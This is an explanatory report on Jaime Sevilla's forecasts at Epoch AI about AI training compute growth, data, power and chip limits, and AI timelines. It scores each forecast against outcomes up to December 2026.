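# Jaime Sevilla's forecasts on compute growth, scaling and AI timelines

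## Who is Jaime Sevilla, and how can his forecasts be scored?

Jaime Sevilla (born April 1996) is a Spanish researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development and uses it to forecast where the technology is heading. He has led Epoch since 2022. Most of his forecasts take a trend Epoch has measured, such as growth in the computation used to train AI models, and extend it by some years. They cover how fast that computation will grow, whether a shortage of data, electricity, chips or money will stop the growth before 2030, and when AI might do all the cognitive work that people do.

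### Career and the origin of Epoch AI

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and studied mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University. According to Henshall's (2024) Time magazine profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, he went back to his old school during his first year at university to give a talk on rationality and AI. Pablo Villalobos, who later became Epoch's first volunteer, was in the audience. According to Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla Molina on Forecasting, Cultural Persistence, and Quantum Computing*, Sevilla went on to a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a visiting post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2020 he began a PhD at the University of Aberdeen on a topic that had little to do with AI trends. His *cv* gives it as explainability in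 Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another.

The trend work was a spare-time project. Sevilla told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in Filan (2024), *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that he was frustrated with how little anyone quantified AI progress. So he and Villalobos took about a hundred important machine learning papers and wrote down how large each model was and what resources had gone into training it. The job soon outgrew two people. Sevilla paused his PhD and called for volunteers, and the group published its findings on compute trends in early 2022. In April of that year, at a retreat, the volunteers decided to become an organisation and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. (A page on Epoch AI's own site gives 2021 as the founding year, perhaps counting from the volunteer group.)

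The list of a hundred papers has since become a public database of more than 3,700 models from 1950 onwards, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Lennart Heim, a member of the founding group, told Henshall that no other database was as exhaustive or rigorous, and that it had helped policymakers who wrote compute thresholds into the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Heim is not a neutral judge, but outside forecasters also rely on the data. Epoch's site still listed Sevilla as director in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* now lists him as co-founder and chief executive officer.

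### His writing on forecasts, and how to pool them

Sevilla was writing about forecasting itself before Epoch existed, mostly on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. His profile there shows 53 posts, 219 comments and collections of posts on aggregating forecasts and on forecasting quantum computing. He also posts on LessWrong, as Jsevillamol. When someone on the EA Forum worried that forecasters could open several accounts and advertise only the best one, Sevilla replied that most people who claim a good record have it tied to a single account on a platform such as Metaculus, which avoids the problem. Metaculus users put probabilities on future events and build up a scored record, but searches turned up no public Metaculus profile or score for Sevilla himself.

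In his best-known argument from this period, published in September 2021, Sevilla recommended combining differing forecasts of the same event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The usual method is to average their probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

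Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1. Sevilla's rule multiplies the odds and takes the square root, which gives about 0.1005, and converts that back to a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or roughly 9%. The plain average is 25.5%. If the first forecaster moves from 1% to 0.1%, the plain average falls only to 25.05%, while the pooled figure under Sevilla's rule falls to about 3%. His main complaint about averaging was that an unsure forecaster can outweigh one who has good reason to be nearly certain.

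Sevilla also had some data to support his rule, which is to take the geometric mean of odds. Ville Satopää and colleagues had pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions on geopolitics, and the rule beat both the plain average and the median. A reader then tried the methods on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. Sevilla's rule scored 0.130 on the Brier scale, where zero is perfect, against 0.138 for the plain average, a real but small gain. The rule is also attractive in theory because, unlike the plain average, it gives the same result whether forecasters pool before or after seeing new evidence, as long as they all agree on how strongly that evidence bears on the question. Each forecaster then multiplies their odds by the same factor, and the geometric mean moves by exactly that factor.

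Others disagreed with Sevilla's rule. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts, one at 1% and one at 10%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is the plain average, 5.5%, but Sevilla's rule gives 3.2%. He later accepted much the same point for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, using AI timelines as his example. A forecaster who makes one forecast assuming that AI will come from today's methods, and another assuming that it will come from emulated minds, should average the probabilities. In the same post he urged people to publish the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a set of forecasts, along with the number of forecasts.

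### Units

One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The totals for recent models are so large that people write them as powers of ten, with 1e26 FLOP meaning 10 to the power 26 FLOP.

A growth rate can be given as a doubling time, a growth factor per year, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so one that doubles every six months grows 4x a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Orders of magnitude are the safest unit for comparing exponential trends, as an exchange between Sevilla and Filan showed. Sevilla said that training compute grows 4x a year while hardware efficiency improves by 35%, and that the first rate was about five times the second. Filan compared the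 percentages and put the ratio nearer twelve. But percentages compound over time, so the rates should be compared in orders of magnitude, which add. In that unit they are about 0.6 and 0.13 a year, and the ratio is close to five, as Sevilla said.

Small differences in these rates matter over a forecast's lifetime. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold at 4x a year and about 3,100-fold at 5x.

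### Estimating what companies do not disclose

Training compute is simple to calculate when a developer publishes enough detail. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first counts operations. For the language models now in use, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × tokens (units of text) × passes over the data. The second uses hardware. For example, OpenAI reported that its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Multiplying that by the 86,400 seconds in a day, the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, and 0.3 gives 8.1e21 FLOP. The 0.3 is an assumption, included because chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for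 all other models, but said they were unsure what figure was best.

The leading companies now seldom publish even this much. Sevilla told Filan how Epoch estimated the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch first guessed how many of Google's own chips had trained the model and for how long, which gave one figure. It then compared Gemini Ultra's published scores on a series of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) with the scores of models whose compute it already knew. It used the relation between compute and score to estimate how much compute Gemini Ultra would have needed. The two figures were close, at around 5e25 FLOP. Sevilla called this a guess that could be off by a factor of five.

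The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two methods rely on different facts. But the hardware estimate depends on the assumed length of the training run. Epoch assumed one to six months and arrived at about 6e25; a range of three to six months would have given 1e26. The benchmark method can overestimate the compute used by a well-trained new model, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute. Epoch tries to limit this bias by comparing a model only with others of similar efficiency. In its work on Chinese compute trends, Epoch reported using this method to estimate undisclosed training compute for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

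Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry. The true value should be within a factor of 3 for "Confident" entries, 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative", each with 90% probability. GPT-4 is labeled Speculative, and at 4x growth a year, a factor of 31 equals about two and a half years of progress in either direction. The factor of five on Gemini Ultra equals about fourteen months. Even the factor of 3 for Confident entries is about the same as the difference between five years of growth at 4x a year and five years at 5x.

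### Who keeps the score

Epoch's forecasts usually have to be scored against Epoch's own estimates, because there are rarely any others. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked its forecasters whether anyone would train a model on at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Its starting point was Epoch's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Poleg also uses Epoch's database to chart the largest run over time in *Frontier training compute*, and warns that recent figures are uncertain and may be revised. Where rival estimates exist, they can differ widely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, alongside other estimates closer to 1e26.

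None of this implies that Epoch deliberately skews its numbers. Random errors in the estimates for single models tend to cancel in a trend drawn through many models, but an error that affects all the recent models in the same direction would distort both the trend and the assessment of the forecast.

Model dates also add some uncertainty. Epoch dates a model by its public release, because outsiders often don't know when training began. Sevilla told Filan that the models companies are testing internally could be two or even four times larger than the released ones. At a growth rate of 4x a year, that is a lead of six months to a year.

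A forecast Sevilla made alone in an interview is better evidence of his judgment than one he published with many co-authors. He is the sole author of two of the ten items from January 2025 to May 2026 on his Epoch AI page. The documentation for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, lists him sixth of nine authors.

### What counts as a hit

A trend extrapolation assumes that a measured growth rate will continue. Only growth after publication can test it, since the earlier data went into making it. The forecast is a hit if later growth for the same class of models stays within the range Sevilla gave, and a miss if growth falls outside that range by more than the likely error in the estimates.

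A feasibility forecast is about what will be possible by some date. Epoch AI made this kind of forecast in its report on whether scaling can continue to 2030, and wrote that actual scaling would depend on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast is correct if somebody carries out a training run of the forecast size in time. It is wrong only if developers want such a run and can pay for it, but run into a physical limit that Epoch AI had forecast they could get past. If nobody tries, the forecast can only be tested by checking whether enough chips, power and data existed.

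Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, talked through AI progress up to 2040 on a podcast. Their account is closer to a modal story, meaning the course of events that the forecaster finds most likely. Each step should be scored separately, as a hit if it happens at about the stated time and a miss if it doesn't. Even an excellent forecaster's story is unlikely to come true in full. For example, ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening.

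A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. It is the hardest kind of forecast to score, because the event is expected to be as likely to come after that date as before it. If Sevilla also gave 10% and 90% dates, an outcome between them is a hit and one outside them is a miss. If he gave only a median, a single outcome is weak evidence of his accuracy unless it falls decades from that date, and the better test is whether several of his medians err in the same direction.

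Five verdicts cover these cases as of December 2026:

- Met: the outcome is in, and it satisfies the test for that kind of forecast.
- Missed: the outcome is in, or the deadline has passed, and the forecast fails the test.
- On track: the date is still ahead, and the measured quantity is about where the forecast implies it should be by now.
- Off track: the date is still ahead, and the measured quantity has departed from the forecast path by more than the likely error.
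- Not yet scorable: the date is still ahead and there is nothing to measure on the way, or the error in the available estimates is wider than the gap between a hit and a miss.

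## Did training compute grow as fast as he projected?

Training compute grew about as fast as Sevilla projected until mid-2025. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4x a year, close to the main rate that he and his colleagues measured in 2022 and well above a slower rate they suggested for the biggest models. Growth since then is harder to estimate because the companies with the largest runs no longer publish enough detail.

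### Three trends, and a projection

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. A straight line on this scale means a constant growth rate. Growth sped up around 2010. In the 19 systems from before then, compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After deep learning took off, compute doubled every 5.7 months by their central estimate, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0.

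They also fitted a separate trend to the very largest models. In late 2015 DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo used far more compute than other systems of the time, and other large companies followed with models 10 to 100 times above the existing trend. The compute of these models doubled only every 9.9 months, with a range of 7.7 to 17.1. But there were just 16 of them, and the group had picked them by intuition before finding a statistical threshold to justify the choice. The group said it was not confident in the split and that the slower growth might be noise. Another reason for doubt, reported in the paper's appendix, is that compute among record-setting models alone grew as fast after September 2015 as before.

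Earlier estimates varied widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 11.5x a year, based on 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov later added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend where there were two. The same few huge models can steepen the fitted trend when they come at the end of a short series and flatten it when they come at the start of the next.

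The paper made no forecast, but a 2022 follow-up post from Epoch AI, *Projecting compute trends*, projected the compute used in the largest training runs. It started from the 6-month doubling time and assumed that growth would eventually fall back to the pace of Moore's law, because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. The timing of the slowdown was a guess, with a 75% weight on the fast trend lasting about 8 more years, 20% on 12 years and 5% on 18. Across 10,000 simulated paths, the median for the largest run was about 8e25 FLOP in 2025 (range 2e25 to 1.4e26) and about 5e28 FLOP in 2030 (range 5e26 to 3e29).

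Sevilla and his colleagues called these figures "projections, not predictions". They did not expect naive extrapolation to predict especially well, chiefly because Moore's law might break down in the next few decades. So it would be unfair to score the post as Sevilla's best guess at the time. It does show, though, that they thought the faster of the two recent trends was the one worth extending.

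### Testing the slopes

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. The table extends each growth rate from there.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest run by mid-2025 | Largest run by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 11.5x | 6e28 FLOP | 2e30 FLOP |
| 6 months (2022 paper, main trend) | 4x | 3e26 FLOP | 2.5e27 FLOP |
| 10 months (2022 paper, largest models) | 2.3x | 2e25 FLOP | 7e25 FLOP |

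According to Epoch AI's work on model counts, the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5e26. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the largest training run grew about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3x a year. That is a doubling time of 5.7 months, which matches the 2022 paper's central estimate. Even if the Grok 4 figure is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the growth rate stays between about 3.4x and 5.3x a year. By this measure, the 6-month trend held up to mid-2025.

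The 10-month trend was too slow. Its figure for mid-2025 is about 25 times too low, and OpenAI had already reached it with GPT-4 in March 2023. Even the fast end of the range, 7.7 months, gives only 7e25 FLOP. The trend looks more accurate if growth is measured from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 instead of GPT-3. Compute then grew about 2.7x a year up to Grok 4, a doubling time of just over 8 months. But that period includes more than four years of data that the group already had when it drew the line, so it is a poor test of how well the trend predicted later growth.

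Grok 4 also lies well above the 2022 projection's range for 2025. But the post specified only the year, and the comparison depends on the month. In January 2025 the largest known training run was still Gemini Ultra, at around 5e25 FLOP, which is well within the range. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both surpassed Gemini Ultra within seven months.

### The 2024 revision

Sevilla and Edu Roldán revisited the question in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, which Epoch AI published in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. The broad trend had barely changed. Compute for notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 and 4.4x a year since the 2022 paper, though the interval on the second figure was 1.5x to 11.8x. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put annual growth since 2010 at 4.4x.

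Compute growth for the largest models looked faster once Sevilla and Roldán dropped the hand-picked group and defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. By that definition, frontier compute had grown 5.3x a year since 2010. Growth still slowed around 2018, but only to 4.2x a year (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x), not to the 2.3x that a 10-month doubling time implies. They suggested that developers had spent the years from 2010 to 2018 catching up with the hardware already available, and that training runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP then needed large dedicated clusters, but they were not confident in this explanation.

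Part of the revision depends on excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. Including both lowers the estimate of growth since 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x. Excluding them seems reasonable for a forecast about language models, and even 3.3x is well above the 2022 figure.

Sevilla and Roldán also checked their rate against known models. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4e25 to 8e25 by the release of Gemini Ultra. The two models' estimated training compute is 2e25 and 5e25 FLOP, respectively. Both models were already in the data used to estimate the rate, which weakens this evidence. Using only models from before GPT-3, they would have had to choose between 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier ones.

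Growth since publication is a better test. They recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for future growth, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Starting from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, that rate implies 4.5e26 to 6.4e26 FLOP by July 2025, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 5e26. The match is partly luck, because the Gemini Ultra figure could be off by a factor of five, but growth matched the forecast up to that point.

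Daniel Kokotajlo also got this right. In their 2024 interview, Filan told Sevilla about a story Kokotajlo had written around 2021 about the coming years, in which the best model of 2024 took 5e25 FLOP to train. Sevilla did not claim to know why growth had been so steady. He said rising budgets explained most of it, and guessed that companies raise them step by step because a huge run that goes wrong wastes a lot of money, and because the same run will be cheaper if they wait.

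### Would growth slow once runs stopped getting longer?

A company can increase the compute in a training run by using more chips, using better chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI found that frontier language models' training time had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that longer runs had accounted for about a third of compute growth since 2018. Training time can't keep growing like this for many years because, as Sevilla had explained to Filan, chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a very long run does worse than a shorter one that starts later. He compared this to the sequencing of the human genome, where, as he recalled, a project that began years later with better technology finished first.

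Epoch put the useful limit on training run length at about nine months and expected frontier runs to reach it around 2027. In the same 2024 interview, Sevilla said, with low confidence, that runs might become two or three times longer. At 1.4x a year, run length doubles in about two years and triples in a little over three, so his view also implied that longer runs would stop adding to compute growth in 2026 or 2027.

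On the September 2025 podcast, Sevilla asked Edelman how long training compute could keep growing 5x a year. She answered that growth had probably already slowed. Companies would settle on training runs of three to six months, she argued, because they need time afterwards to turn a model into a product and can't wait too long. Without the growth in training time, compute would grow 2.5x to 3x a year.

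Sevilla called this "a pretty bold claim". He pointed to the giant data centers under construction and said he believed xAI had used nearly all of its Memphis cluster to train Grok. Edelman replied that Grok 3 had used about 80,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 to 200,000, and that Grok 4 was Grok 3 with a smaller amount of extra training. Sevilla said this moved him "a bit in your direction" and that growth might already be slowing. He still expected only a modest drop from 5x, because he remembered training times growing by about 30% a year. Edelman thought they were growing faster than that.

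Epoch's published numbers are closer to his side of this exchange. Dividing overall growth of 5x a year by the 1.4x growth in training times leaves about 3.6x. A rate of 2.5x or 3x would require training times to have grown by 1.7x to 2x a year, or overall growth to have been below 5x.

The two then agreed that the largest run would reach about 1e29 FLOP by the end of the decade, which they described as a thousand times more than current runs. A thousandfold rise in five years requires growth of 4x a year. Growth of 3x a year gives only a 243-fold rise, and 2.5x gives 98-fold, so Edelman's slowdown is inconsistent with the thousandfold rise.

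The 1e29 figure is easier to defend than "a thousand times", which matches it only if current runs were about 1e26 FLOP. Grok 4 had already used 5e26. Going from there to 1e29 is a 200-fold rise, which needs growth of about 2.6x a year until the end of 2030, within Edelman's range. A thousandfold increase on Grok 4 would be 5e29, more than the 2e29 that Epoch had judged feasible by 2030. It therefore matters which version they meant, and Sevilla used the thousandfold one when he reasoned about what AI could do in the 2030s.

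### GPT-5, GPT-6 and the missing estimates

In the same month, Sevilla and several colleagues wrote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. This had never happened in the GPT series. Each whole-number generation had used about 100 times the compute of the last, and the publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed around 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

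This happened because extra compute became most useful at a later stage of training. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to be useful, and until 2024 pre-training usually took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. New methods for training models to reason made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and experimental results to apply those methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

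That saving could only happen once. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of the budget, it would equal the rest of the budget after eight months, and scaling it further would mean scaling the whole run. The post therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably be trained with more compute than GPT-4.5. It also acknowledged that shortages of training data or suitable practice tasks might get in the way, and that a return to the old trend might not last long.

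OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. Searches found no public estimate from Epoch of the compute used to train it. The indirect evidence favors the forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as the first from Stargate, OpenAI's giant data center project. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese games site 3DM, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company had used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to train the model.

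The chip count allows a rough estimate of GPT-6's training compute. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5e15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them average 30% of that speed, they do about 6e26 FLOP in three months and 1.2e27 in six, and 8-bit arithmetic could double both figures. Epoch expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which suggests its compute was at or below 5e26 FLOP. On these numbers, GPT-6 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run lasted, and a one-month run would have used only about 2e26 FLOP. The forecast can't be scored yet, though it looks more likely right than wrong.

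### Has growth slowed since Grok 4?

A September 2026 copy of a page on Epoch AI's site still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after the model's release. A lack of disclosure is a more likely explanation than a halt in growth. Outsiders have informally guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was trained with around 1e27 FLOP, about the same as the upper end of the 16-bit estimate for GPT-6.

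Even so, these figures are low for the old trend. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Gemini Ultra would have put the largest run between about 2e27 and 4e27 FLOP by September 2026, when GPT-6 came out. If GPT-6 is the largest run and used 1.2e27 FLOP, growth since Grok 4 has been only about 2x a year. On the most generous assumptions, that GPT-6 trained for six months entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, growth has been a little under 4x a year. That looks more like Edelman's slowdown than Sevilla's 5x, but growth since mid-2025 can't be scored yet, because an undisclosed run of 3e27 FLOP at any of the leading companies would reverse the conclusion.

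The companies have the computers for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, or over 4e26 FLOP. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage 225 repeats a month by the end of 2027, so three months there would give more than 1e28 FLOP. Compute spending is also rising, by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). But that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so the largest single run need not grow at the same rate.

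Over a longer period, the world's supply of chips matters more. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5x a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5x a year. The leading companies can expand their computing capacity faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI warned in 2026 that this may last only a few years.

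The forecast of 1e29 FLOP by 2030 could still prove about right despite such a slowdown. If compute for the largest training run grew by only 2.5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 8e28 FLOP by the end of 2030, which is slightly below 1e29 but far less than a thousandfold rise from Grok 4. Neither version of the forecast can be scored yet.

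## Have data, power, chips or money limited scaling as he predicted?

As of December 2026, shortages of data, power, chips or money had not stopped training runs from growing. In 2022 Sevilla and his colleagues wrongly projected that developers would run out of good text before 2026. Their later forecasts put the limits around 2030, and most of what can be measured so far is close to the path those forecasts implied.

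### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) reported in *Will we run out of data?* that the datasets used to train language models were growing by more than 50% a year, and that the largest held about 2 trillion words. The world's stock of text was growing by only about 7% a year, so datasets would eventually catch up with it, at a date that depended on what counted as usable text.

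Developers preferred text that had passed a filter, such as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and web pages that many readers had recommended. The group estimated the amount of text in digitized books, papers and public code and assumed that these made up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, which gave about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. Their central estimate was that datasets would reach that limit in 2024, and they thought this would almost certainly happen before 2027. If developers accepted text of any quality, the group expected them to run out between 2030 and 2050.

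The 2024 version of the paper started from the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find, which holds about 510 trillion tokens. The group adjusted this figure for text quality and for repeated training on the same text, which left an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Models would use up that stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date would come a year or two earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra data to make them cheaper to run.

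Nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, so the new stock was roughly 35 times larger, which is the main reason the date moved. At the 2022 rate of dataset growth, the larger stock would have lasted almost seven more years, but datasets were also growing faster, so the date moved by only four.

The 2022 projection wrongly had dataset growth slowing sharply once datasets reached the high-quality stock. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Meta trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model on more than 30 trillion tokens. That is nearly three times the high-quality stock. The largest known dataset grew about 2.7x a year from October 2022 to Behemoth in 2025, up from 1.7x before. This is probably because developers found better ways to pick good text out of the rest of the web, a possibility Villalobos and his co-authors had listed among their caveats.

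The 2028 date can't be judged yet. If datasets kept growing at 2.7x a year from Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens, they would reach 400 trillion around the end of 2027. That fits the forecast well, but the extrapolation relies on one disclosed dataset.

### Why Sevilla didn't expect data to be the main limit

Sevilla worked out for Filan how big a training run the web's text could support. A widely used rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 4e14 tokens would support a model with 2e13 parameters. Multiplying parameters by tokens and by six gives a run of about 5e28 FLOP.

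He then did the same for chips. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, could do about 1e15 operations a second, and the company was making roughly a million of them a year. If one company had a full year's output and ran every chip at full speed for 100 days, or about 1e7 seconds, it could do 1e28 FLOP. There was enough text for a run five times larger. Real training runs typically reach 30% of full speed, which would widen the gap to about 17-fold. Sevilla concluded that developers were short of chips rather than text.

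He expected companies to turn to other kinds of data once text ran short. Images and video might triple the available data. Because the optimal amount of training compute grows with the square of the data, that would allow about ten times more compute, which he thought might extend scaling by a couple of years. After that, companies could try synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models. He recalled that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, so ten years of their output would be about as large as the indexed web. He wasn't sure this would work, since some studies had found that models get worse when they train on the output of other models. He mainly argued that companies had hardly tried it yet and would soon have a strong reason to.

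Developers have since moved partly in this direction. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens what led to the successful ones, so the model generates much of its own training data. Checking the answers also filters out many bad attempts. This kind of training expanded quickly from late 2024, and by October 2025 Sevilla and his co-author Anton Troynikov expected it and synthetic data to use much of the compute in future giant clusters.

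Sevilla's forecast that data would not be the main limit is therefore on track, but developers have probably not yet used up the web's text, which would be its hardest test. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and predicts a data wall after that year.

### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in which Sevilla and several colleagues asked whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until the end of the decade. The largest run at the end of 2023 was about 5e25 FLOP, and six years of growth at that rate would bring it to about 2e29 FLOP. They estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

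| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 4e14 to 2e16 tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. Each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the group expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would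 need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 GW.

To estimate supply, they assumed that US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run. That run would have 8 GW, not much more than the 6 GW required.

Chip supply depended mostly on how fast manufacturers could expand chip packaging and the production of the fast memory that goes with the chips. The central estimate was that a single training run could use the computing power of 100 million H100s, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The data estimate used the same stock of web text as before, with 50% growth by 2030, and images, audio and video could triple the supply.

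Latency, the least familiar of the four constraints, limits how much training fits into a few months. Each training step has to finish before the next one starts, and each takes some minimum time however many chips there are. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text helps less and less. The resulting limit lay well above 2e29 FLOP.

The group concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit scaling first, followed by chips. Feasibility isn't certain, because the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall below 2e29. The forecast only covers whether such a run is possible, so it can be correct even if no company pays for one.

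### Power and chips in 2026

The power supply has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 1.1 GW when Epoch AI listed it as the largest known. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 6 GW in 2028. AI computing worldwide was already using tens of gigawatts by July 2026, while the 2024 report's central estimate for the US alone was 30 GW in 2030.

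Computing power at a single site is a stricter test, because the 6 GW figure assumes the more efficient chips of 2030. If 100 million H100-equivalents can do a run of 9e29 FLOP, a run of 2e29 FLOP requires about 22 million. In November 2026 the largest AI data center was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. The computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months, but the plans Epoch lists for the next few years imply slightly slower growth. The largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which implies a doubling about every ten months. At that pace a single site would reach 22 million in spring 2030, just in time to complete the run that year.

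Growth of 4x a year from 5e25 FLOP implies a training run of about 3e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough to pre-train a model using about 4e27 FLOP. So the computers for an on-trend run exist, though the largest known runs are smaller.

Chips look less likely to be the limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Sevilla, estimates that Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of its two main Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, and that these provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the world total was around 20 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need slightly more than that. But even if the total grew only 1.5x a year, much slower than at present, it would reach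 about 100 million by the end of 2029. The run would then need just over a fifth of the total, within the 10% to 40% that the 2024 report estimated one company could gather.

Production has also grown more than Sevilla was willing to assume. In 2024 he thought output could plausibly rise from one million leading chips a year to ten million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. But Epoch AI also reports that growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x.

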